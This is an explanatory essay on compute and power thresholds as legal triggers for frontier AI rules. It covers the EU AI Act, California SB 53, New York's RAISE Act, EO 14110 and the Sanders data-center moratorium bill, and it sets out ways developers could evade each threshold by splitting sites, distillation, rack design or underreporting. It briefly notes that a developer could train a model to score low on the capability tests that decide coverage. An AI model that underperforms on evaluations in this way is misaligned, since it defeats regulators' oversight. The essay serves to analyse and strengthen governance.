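# Power thresholds and compute thresholds as legal triggers for frontier AI, and the problem of split sites

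## What a regulatory trigger is and how megawatts relate to training compute

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies train at very high cost. Governments that want special duties for these models, such as safety testing, incident reporting or protection against theft, must decide which models or companies the duties cover. They do this with a trigger, a measurable fact that makes a legal duty apply. Triggers are common in other fields. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra obligations on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

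For frontier AI, lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as the trigger. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set it at 10^26. Since 2026, some bills and orders have used a data center's electrical capacity instead. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would halt the construction of AI data centers. Leaving aside its tests of location and ownership, a site counts as an AI data center under the bill if it develops or runs AI models at scale, or if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts (MW) together with the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

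Much of the dispute over whether operations or megawatts make the better trigger is about how well a regulator can infer one from the other.

### What makes a good trigger

A regulatory trigger should track the risk that the law addresses. Regulators should be able to measure it before a company releases the model, and preferably before training starts, because some duties, such as guarding the model's files, only help if they begin in time. It should also be hard to game, so that a company has to give up something it values to lower the number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists these criteria and adds that the number should be cheap to calculate, that outsiders should be able to check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it should rise with a developer's budget, which keeps startups and academics out of scope.

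These properties conflict. The direct way to find dangerous models would be to measure danger, but nobody can do that reliably before a model exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats training compute as a less direct measure of risk than a model's capabilities, which are already an imperfect proxy, but compute is relatively easy to measure. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute thresholds mainly because they let regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly.

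Heim and Koessler draw a practical rule from the trade-off: a crude measure should switch on only light or provisional duties, such as notification and testing, and the results of the tests should decide anything heavier. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise treat a compute threshold as a filter. It seems fair to hold power thresholds to the same rule, and a halt on construction is about as heavy as a duty gets. (The Sanders bill is also about electricity prices, emissions and the consent of neighbors, though, and for those harms megawatts are much less of a stand-in.)

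The argument for treating training compute as a sign of risk has three steps. More compute lowers a model's error rate in a regular way, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Using power as the measure adds two more steps, because a facility's megawatts set only an upper limit on the computation its chips can perform, and the operator may use all, some or none of that computation to train one model.

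Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. But a developer can use fewer megawatts without weakening the model by training for more days.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. People also use "compute" for a rate, the number of operations per second. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), writes FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the rate. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip,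 performs 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s, so a week of running at full speed adds up to 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

The end point of training is less clear. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run over a huge body of data, because the fine-tuning that followed typically added about 1 percent more compute. The EU counts all compute used to improve the model before release. The difference was small in 2024, but it matters more now that developers also train models heavily to reason after pre-training, a shift EPRI was already considering in 2025.

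Because chips differ, analysts often state a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets one H100 at 1.979×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chip performs about half as many.

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so a megawatt is also a rate. Rated capacity is the most power that a facility's equipment is designed to draw. Peak load is the most that the facility actually draws, or that its owner expects it to draw, and it depends on the interval over which the load is averaged. Florida's SB 484 uses the highest average load over 15 minutes, according to FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold*. Average draw is the energy that a site uses over a long period divided by the length of that period. Epoch AI estimates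 that large AI data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the gap.

Whether a site meets a power threshold can depend on which measure of power the law uses. IT power feeds the servers, storage and network, while total facility power also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility capacity. If the campus drew 60 to 80 percent of that capacity, it would use roughly 170 to 230 MW. A 250 MW threshold would therefore cover the campus if it applied to total facility capacity, but not if it applied to IT power or to a draw in that range.

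### From megawatts to operations

The conversion needs one formula:

training compute (FLOP) = facility power (watts) × time (seconds) × useful FLOP per joule

The last term is a property of the hardware and of how well the developer uses it:

useful FLOP per joule = useful FLOP/s per chip ÷ facility watts per chip

A 20 MW site full of H100s that does nothing but train one model for 100 days uses 1.73×10^14 joules (2×10^7 joules per second for 8.64×10^6 seconds).

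An H100 has a design power of 700 W. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by about 1.82 to include the processors, memory and networking around the chip, and by another 1.14 for cooling and losses at an efficient AI site, which gives about 1,450 W per chip. EPRI's figures range from 1,275 W for the server alone to about 1,500 W in a large cluster. This section uses 1.4 kW per chip.

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. EPRI estimates that large runs achieve 30 to 40 percent of peak speed. At 40 percent, an H100 delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s.

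Dividing 4×10^14 by 1,400 gives 2.9×10^11 useful FLOP per joule, and multiplying that by 1.73×10^14 joules gives about 5×10^25 FLOP. Counting chips gives the same total, since 20 MW supports about 14,300 H100s. A site at the Sanders bill's limit could therefore train a model in a little over three months using about five times the EU's compute threshold, or half the revoked American one.

The site won't draw its full 20 MW, but this doesn't change the compute estimate much. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that individual machines average 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum power during frontier training. If the 20 MW is rated capacity, it determines how many chips fit on the site, and those chips do the same work whether the site draws 20 MW or 14 MW. At the lower draw, the site uses less energy but performs proportionally more FLOP per joule.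 Putting metered energy into a formula whose efficiency figure assumes rated power would therefore understate the compute, by about 30 percent at 14 MW.

The formula does reasonably well for Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 100,000 H100s with a peak capacity of around 150 MW, for perhaps 120 days. The formula gives 4.4×10^26 FLOP, and EPRI's figure is roughly 4×10^26. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, since analysts often estimate training compute from chip counts and run length. The same paper puts the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 at 22 MW for 90 to 100 days, and Grok 3's compute at 20 times GPT-4's. That works out to about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which was trained on chips a generation older than H100s. The formula gives more than twice that for an H100 site of nearly the same size.

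The same calculation can be done for a current chip, Nvidia's GB300. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it performs 5×10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and half that at 16, with a design power of 1,400 W. Nvidia's own page lists 7.2×10^17 FLOP/s at 8 bits for a rack of 72, or 10^16 per chip, which is twice SemiAnalysis's figure. Nvidia's headline figures normally assume that the chip can skip over zeros in the data, and Epoch AI halves them because most workloads can't exploit this.

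The power per chip is less certain. SemiAnalysis gives an "all-in" figure of 2.12 kW. That looks low for a whole facility, because the server maker Lenovo gives a peak of up to 155 kW for its version of the 72-chip rack, or 2.15 kW per chip before any cooling equipment outside the rack. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 to reach total facility power in its breakdown of power use within AI data centers, a ratio based on the preceding GB200 generation. For a 1,400 W chip, that gives 3.4 kW. The table uses both 2.12 kW and 3.4 kW, with 40 percent utilization throughout.

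| Chip and number format | Facility power per chip | Chips at 20 MW | Useful FLOP/s per chip | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 kW | 14,300 | 4×10^14 | 4.9×10^25 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.4 kW | 14,300 | 7.9×10^14 | 9.8×10^25 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 3.4 kW | 5,900 | 1×10^15 | 5.1×10^25 |
| GB300, 16-bit | 2.12 kW | 9,400 | 1×10^15 | 8.2×10^25 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 3.4 kW | 5,900 | 2×10^15 | 1.0×10^26 |
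| GB300, 8-bit | 2.12 kW | 9,400 | 2×10^15 | 1.6×10^26 |

The 8-bit rows are the relevant ones for new models because Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses that format. Its estimates for the Abilene campus are consistent with those rows. The campus now has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power, and a 20 MW portion of it, including cooling, would produce about 1.2×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

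Much of the apparent progress from 5×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP comes from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. Chips do become more efficient over time, so a megawatt yields more FLOP each year, but the GB300 performs only about a quarter more 8-bit operations per watt than the H100. An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one and uses less energy. A compute threshold counts the two equally unless its drafters specify otherwise, so two companies could use the same chips and the same amount of electricity and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

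The values in the rows span a factor of about three. A regulator who knows a site's megawatts, the length of a run, and that the site did nothing else during the run can estimate its compute with roughly that precision.

### A total and a rate

A compute threshold applies to the total computation used in training, while a power threshold applies to the rate at which a site uses electricity. Total computation also depends on how long training lasts, so a site that stays below a power threshold can still exceed a compute threshold if it trains for long enough.

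As a round figure, a 20 MW site with current chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With the same chips, a 10 MW site would take 200 days and a 5 MW site 400. All three developers would reach a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a 20 MW power threshold would never cover the two smaller sites, however long they ran.

Developers will only wait so long for a training run to finish. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days, and the longest run among the large models listed in EPRI's paper, Falcon-180B's, took 180. The paper also cites a 2022 calculation by Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish at the same time with a better model. At roughly 10^24 FLOP a day, a 20 MW site that trained for 14 months would reach a little over 4×10^26 FLOP, about what xAI used to train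 Grok 3. So a power threshold does cap total training compute in practice, but loosely, and the cap depends on how long the developer is willing to train.

A compute threshold applies to a model, and the duty naturally falls on the company that trains it. But a power threshold applies to a building or campus, and the company training a model there may own neither the site nor the chips. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI.

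A law can set a rate trigger in computing units instead of electrical ones. Alongside its 10^26 threshold, the revoked American order put reporting duties on single data centers with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. At 8-bit speeds this is about 50,000 H100s, or 70 MW at 1.4 kW each. Using FLOP/s removes the uncertainty about watts per chip, but the trigger still doesn't account for how long training lasts or how many sites it uses. Fenwick points out that developers who spread training over weaker connections might train frontier models without triggering such a rule.

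### Several sites, and the points in dispute

Multi-site training means training one model on chips in two or more distant data centers under one coordinator. Site splitting means dividing a project into several facilities so that each stays below a legal limit. Either can happen without the other. A company may link two enormous campuses because no single grid connection is big enough, or split a project that will never train anything. Together they would let a developer train one model with more total power than the limit while keeping each site below it, unless the law has an aggregation rule, a test that counts several facilities as one.

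Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues, and the drafters of the EU's AI Act favor training compute as the legal trigger. Supporters of power thresholds would rather regulate something that outsiders can see. *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how Epoch AI finds large AI sites in satellite photographs by their cooling equipment. Others would tie the legal duties to the developer as a company, or to the chips.

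The choice between power and compute thresholds depends on four disputed questions. Can regulators tell from a facility's power that frontier training is happening there? Can a developer spread a training run over sites that each stay below the limit, and at what cost? Can the law count those sites together? Does a rule that regulators enforce through the grid apply to a data center that generates its own electricity on its side of the utility meter?

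## The case for training-compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that, of the facts a law could use, training compute is the best one a regulator can have early. They do not claim that it measures danger, only that it sorts models by capability well enough to decide which ones deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler made this argument in 2024, and Pistillo and colleagues, at the Institute for Law and AI, list much the same advantages. Compute also has an important advantage over megawatts, because a model's total training compute stays the same whether the developer trains it in one building or in five.

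### Why count operations

A developer has to reserve chips well before a large run, so it works out the compute in advance. The EU's AI Act relies on this. One of its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, notes that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and Pistillo and colleagues describe further problems with relying on them alone. Evaluators have no standard method, and a test can show that a model has a capability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. A developer who knows which test determines whether the rules apply can also train the model to score low on it.

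Compute predicts capability only loosely, and supporters of thresholds cite this as a reason to test the largest models first. When OpenAI developed GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the ability appeared abruptly at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, nobody can list beforehand what a model of unprecedented size will be able to do. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes setting the threshold just above the compute of the models already tested, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing.

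The compute used in a training run also tracks its cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. University labs and most startups can't afford that, so the threshold exempts them without the law having to define a startup. This advantage is shrinking, because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

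### The laws and what they switch on

Three laws use a compute threshold for frontier models.

| Law | Compute test | Further test | What it switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53, every frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None | A public transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), protection for whistleblowers |
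| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same | Over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | In addition, a published safety framework, catastrophic-risk assessments, regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

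The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider may show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Act therefore provides a remedy for errors in both directions, which partly answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure.

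SB 53 has no such remedy, but it requires less, and most of its duties concern disclosure. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started to train one and intends to use enough compute, so the duties can begin before the total reaches 10^26. The definition does not mention data centers. Companies below the $500 million threshold must still make the transparency and incident reports, but the act's fines apply only to those above it.

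Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, asking whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26-operation threshold but imposed lighter duties.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, as well as some distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that bring the act close to California's, and it is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

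No federal statute seems to set a compute threshold for frontier models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as acting "in the absence of federal action." An executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't override a state statute by itself. Congress could override one, and California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

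### Executive Order 14110 and the single datacenter

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere (Federal Register, 2023). It had one test for models and another for computing clusters, and only the model test still worked when a project was split across several sites.

The threshold for the model test was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Wherever the chips were located, companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the federal government on their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

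Under the cluster test, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained anything on it. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster meant "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter," with networking of over 100 gigabits per second between them and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

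Performing 10^20 16-bit operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 MW at 1.4 kW each. For 8-bit operations, the figure is the 70 MW mentioned earlier. The order did not specify a format, but its reference to a "theoretical maximum" in integer or floating-point operations suggests the faster 8-bit rate, which would put the trigger at 70 MW. At the 8-bit rate, 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s would be enough. They need about 42 MW at 2.12 kW each or 68 MW at 3.4 kW, the two estimates used earlier.

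Suppose a company put 90,000 H100s in each of two data centers in different states, at about 126 MW per site, and joined them with the fastest cable it could buy. Counting 16-bit operations, each site would reach about 9×10^19 operations per second, so the cluster test would cover neither. Together they could perform about 6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, six times the threshold for models. The company would still have had to report the model, but the government would have had no separate report of the chips, so it would have relied on the developer to say that the run was taking place.

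A less noticed part of the order had a worse version of the same gap. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim definition covered a model only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster in a single datacenter with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented the two sites above would therefore not have been reported, however large the model.

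The Commerce Department appears to have noticed the problem with location. Its proposed reporting rule of September 2024, quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, dropped the reference to a single datacenter and raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Two sites with a fast enough link might then have counted as one cluster, although a lawyer could argue that "data center networking" means the cables inside a building. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule, so the question never came up.

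### Does compute still measure capability?

The best-known critique of compute thresholds, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), came out while the order was in force. It argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B scored higher than Falcon-180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

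This evidence against thresholds is weaker than it first appears. A model's parameter count does not determine its training compute, since a developer can train a small model on much more text. The comparison also covers models released at different times. It shows that newer methods get more out of each operation, which supporters of thresholds accept, but a regulator has to sort models of the same generation. Within a generation, the most capable language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, according to Transformer's essay. Heim and Koessler similarly reply to Hooker that she overlooks the limited role of thresholds as a first filter.

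Hooker's criticism of the numbers themselves is stronger. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The order's biology threshold worked poorly. One protein model had already exceeded it sixfold without any obvious increase in danger, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Even Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute thresholds make sense in biology.

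Her alternative is a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would keep the threshold current, but performance is only known after training. Developers could no longer be sure at the planning stage whether the law applied, and that certainty is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

Better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, according to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Over three years, that amounts to a factor of 16, so a capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods would take about 6×10^24 in 2026, below even the EU's threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the general case for governing AI through compute, but acknowledges that this progress and better hardware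 will weaken many such rules.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, it should cover frontier models and rise as the frontier moves. If it is meant to keep track of that capability as cheaper models acquire it, it should fall. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both, and Transformer's essay sets the question aside. Pistillo and colleagues offer a partial answer, that watching the first models with a capability gives society time to prepare defenses before it spreads. That seems right, but it means that a compute threshold does not itself contain the capability.

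In practice, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when tens of models were about to cross the threshold. California's act requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027, but the review produces only recommendations to the legislature.

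A developer can also save compute by starting from an existing model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related kinds of reuse cut compute by up to about a factor of ten, and that enlarging a smaller trained model saves 20 to 76 percent. They warn that these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes.

The laws treat distillation unevenly. SB 53 counts the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under 10^26 operations by training in stages. It does not clearly count the compute used to train a separate teacher model. A student model trained with 10^25 operations on the outputs of a 10^26 model could come close to the teacher's capabilities and remain outside the law. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training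 data, including a teacher's outputs, but apparently not the compute used to train the teacher. The RAISE Act as first passed covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

The most serious objection to training-compute thresholds is that a model can do better by using more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, and no current threshold would capture this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, US and British regimes and found that none of them addresses compute used after training. The definition in SB 53 does not count it either.

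Cost limits this route for products with many users. If an answer costs one cent, the same answer with 100 to 1,000 times the compute costs one to ten dollars. But that price is hardly an obstacle for a person planning a cyberattack or a company using its best model in-house for research, because they need only a few good answers.

Developers also now use much more reinforcement learning in training to produce reasoning models. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, and expected that later improvements would not let a model skip generations. That advice is now outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, now that reinforcement learning and run-time compute matter more. Transformer's essay had suggested counting reinforcement learning as well, and SB 53 does. This fixes the gap in measuring training compute,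 but it doesn't account for run-time compute. For that, a law would need another way to cover models, such as the EU's power to designate a model based on its capabilities.

### Splitting a run, and hiding one

Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers would learn to train one model across many data centers and that compute thresholds would then stop working. His example is a know-your-customer rule, which makes data center owners check the identity of anyone who uses enough computing to train a covered model. A customer could avoid the check by splitting the run among three or four facilities and staying below the threshold at each.

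Ball's argument is convincing against thresholds that attach to a facility or a customer account, such as the cluster test in Executive Order 14110, but much weaker against thresholds that attach to a model. Dividing 10^26 operations among four sites does not reduce the total, so the developer would owe the same duties under the AI Act or SB 53. Power thresholds apply to facilities, so the argument is stronger against them than against training-compute thresholds.

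Splitting a training run across sites does make it harder to detect. If the sites have different owners, none of them sees the whole run, so nobody outside the company can total its compute. Transformer's essay argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is plausible for well-known companies with investors and thousands of employees, and Ball says he does not worry much about them either. He also doubted in 2024 whether a run could cross sites with different owners or different types of chip. But the essay's argument weakens as training gets cheaper. At the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost around $35 million in 2026, putting it within reach of organizations with less to lose.

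### Who does the counting

All of these laws start from the developer's own figure for training compute, but researchers have no agreed standard for calculating it. Estimates usually leave out failed and experimental runs, and Hooker lists cases that no rule settles, such as a product that combines several separately trained models. Because of these gaps and the factor of two between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, an honest developer and a regulator could disagree about the total, and a less honest developer could report a figure just below the threshold.

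SB 53 does not require developers to disclose a model's training compute. Their transparency reports include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add their risk assessments. A company that puts its total at 9×10^25 operations, just under the threshold, publishes nothing. The act protects an employee with safety responsibilities who believes the total is over the threshold and tells the attorney general. The yearly review must also consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

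Heim and Koessler suggest relying on cloud providers to measure training compute. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and from those records they can estimate how many operations a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This should work well when a developer rents everything from one company. If it rents from several, someone has to combine the records. If it owns its chips, as Google does, outsiders have to rely mostly on physical evidence from the buildings, their cooling equipment and their power supply.

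## The case for power thresholds

The main attraction of a power threshold is that developers usually have to buy their electricity from someone else, whereas a developer that owns its chips can keep its training compute secret. The utility meters the site's use and has no reason to undercount, since it would lose money. It also has a record of peak load, because large customers generally pay for their highest demand in the month as well as their total energy. The reading is the same whether the chips perform 8-bit or 16-bit operations, and nobody has to decide whether failed training runs count.

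Electrical capacity also gives earlier notice. To connect a 200 MW site to the grid, a company must apply to the utility, which has to study the request and may have to build a substation or a transmission line. This process often takes years. With current chips, 20 MW can perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a regulator who sees an application for 200 MW can infer that someone wants enough capacity for 10^27. The regulator learns this before the building exists, and probably before the developer has designed the model. California's SB 53 can apply early too, but that depends on the developer's intentions, which outsiders can't observe.

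The finished site is hard to hide, since it needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which analysts already look for in satellite photographs. Paperwork is easier to disguise. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, point local officials to advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on recognizing a data center developer's permit application, which may describe the project only as "light industrial." The requested load can reveal such a project, because very few light-industrial buildings need 50 MW. Building inspectors already check the construction of these sites, air-quality agencies permit the backup generators, and utility commissions oversee what the utility spends on the connection. These officials know little about AI, but they wouldn't need to know much to enforce a limit in megawatts.

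A power threshold also does better on what may be the worst problem for training-compute thresholds, which is that they don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. Chips need electricity whether they are training a model or running one, so a company that makes up for a smaller training run with 100 times more compute per answer still needs the electricity for it. This only partly solves the problem, because run-time compute is much easier to scatter over small sites than training is. Copies of a model can answer different questions in different buildings without exchanging any data.

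Although utilities have these records, an AI regulator would not automatically see them, because utilities usually keep a customer's consumption confidential. The GRID Act, a 2026 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make data centers publish their current and future utility use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the bill would also bar new facilities that demand at least 20 MW from connecting to the grid. Those sites would have to generate their own power, so regulators would have no utility meter readings for the sites they most want to watch.

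### From a 2023 post to a 2026 bill

The idea of monitoring energy use goes back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority for the most advanced AI projects. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect and audit any effort above a threshold of capability, or of "resources like compute," and could restrict how the developer deployed its systems. OpenAI added that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way" toward making this workable.

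In that proposal, the threshold was capability or compute, and energy was a way to check on developers. A regulator could follow the proposal by comparing a developer's reported FLOP with the electricity its sites used. Making every site above some number of megawatts subject to the law goes further, and the arguments from metering and early notice support using energy as a check at least as well as they support using it as a threshold. The post also raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. A cap on new electrical capacity would work somewhat like that, because it would limit how quickly developers could add computation.

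The main bill that uses a power threshold for AI safety is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House companion, H.R. 9442, on June 24. By late August, the House bill had 15 sponsors, all Democrats.

The bill's aim is broader than electricity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from Sanders's office, describes "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity." Of the 16 findings that open the bill, 15 are about AI itself, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity and a sentence from the 2023 OpenAI post on the need for coordination among leading developers. The other is about a data center Meta is building in Louisiana,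 which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

### What counts as an AI data center

The House and U.S. Senate versions share the same definition, which covers buildings, equipment and "stationary items" such as server racks. These must pass tests of location and ownership, and a test of either use or power.

- **Location.** They stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites."
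- **Ownership.** One entity owns or operates them, or entities under common control do. It makes no difference whether a site has one occupant or many.
- **Use.** Someone uses them to develop or operate AI models "at scale."
- **Power.** Their maximum rated capacity or their total peak load exceeds 20 MW, and they can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts (kW) to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid.

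A site is covered if either measure of power reaches the threshold, so an owner can't avoid coverage by running a 25 MW site at 15 MW. The test also doesn't depend on the grid, so a site with its own turbines counts like any other.

The bill's location and ownership tests together determine which sites the power test applies to. The bill adds up the megawatts of connected sites under common control, whereas Executive Order 14110 covered machines in a single datacenter.

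The rack and cooling requirements are meant to separate AI hardware from ordinary servers, but developers could avoid them fairly easily. By EPRI's figures, a standard server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW. A developer could put one air-cooled server in each rack, wire the building so that no rack could receive 20 kW, and fill 100 MW with H100s without meeting the power test. This would need more floor space and longer cables, and it would rule out the newest equipment, since a full rack of GB300s needs far more than 20 kW. The requirements would therefore cover most new frontier sites, but a patient developer with older chips could avoid them.

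### Does a fiber link make two sites "connected"?

Suppose a company builds two 15 MW sites 40 miles apart and joins them with a private fiber-optic cable. Together they could perform about 1.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than California's threshold. If the law treats the cable as connecting them, the company has one 30 MW data center and can't build it; otherwise, it has two sites that both fall below the power threshold.

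American courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the items before it. "Contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe where land lies, so on that reading "otherwise connected" would mean some other physical tie, such as a shared substation or a private road. But courts also try to give every word meaning, and "otherwise" suggests a connection that does not depend on nearness. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, slightly supports the wider reading, since it refers simply to "a facility or connected facilities." The summary is loose, though, and also leaves out the ownership test and the alternative of rated capacity.

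The wider reading covers too much. Amazon, Google and Microsoft link their data centers with private fiber. If those links count, all of a company's linked data centers in the country could form a single AI data center with thousands of megawatts. The company could then not upgrade a 2 MW building full of ordinary servers, because some other building on the network had liquid cooling. A court would probably hesitate to read two vague words that way, and seems more likely to adopt the narrower reading. The bill doesn't give the Energy Department any power to write rules on the question. Even if it did, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*.

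A drafter could avoid both problems by counting distant sites together only when they work on the same model. Regulators would then need to know what the chips were doing, which they can't learn from a power meter.

### Renting from several landlords

The ownership test deals well with one kind of splitting. If ten tenants each take 3 MW in the same building, the landlord still owns a 30 MW facility.

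The bill deals badly with a developer who rents from several companies. Suppose a developer rents computing time from three unrelated cloud companies, each with a 15 MW site, and trains one model on all 45 MW, which could perform over 2×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The cloud companies own and operate the buildings and the chips, and none of them controls the others, so the bill would treat the sites as three separate facilities, even if fiber made them "connected."

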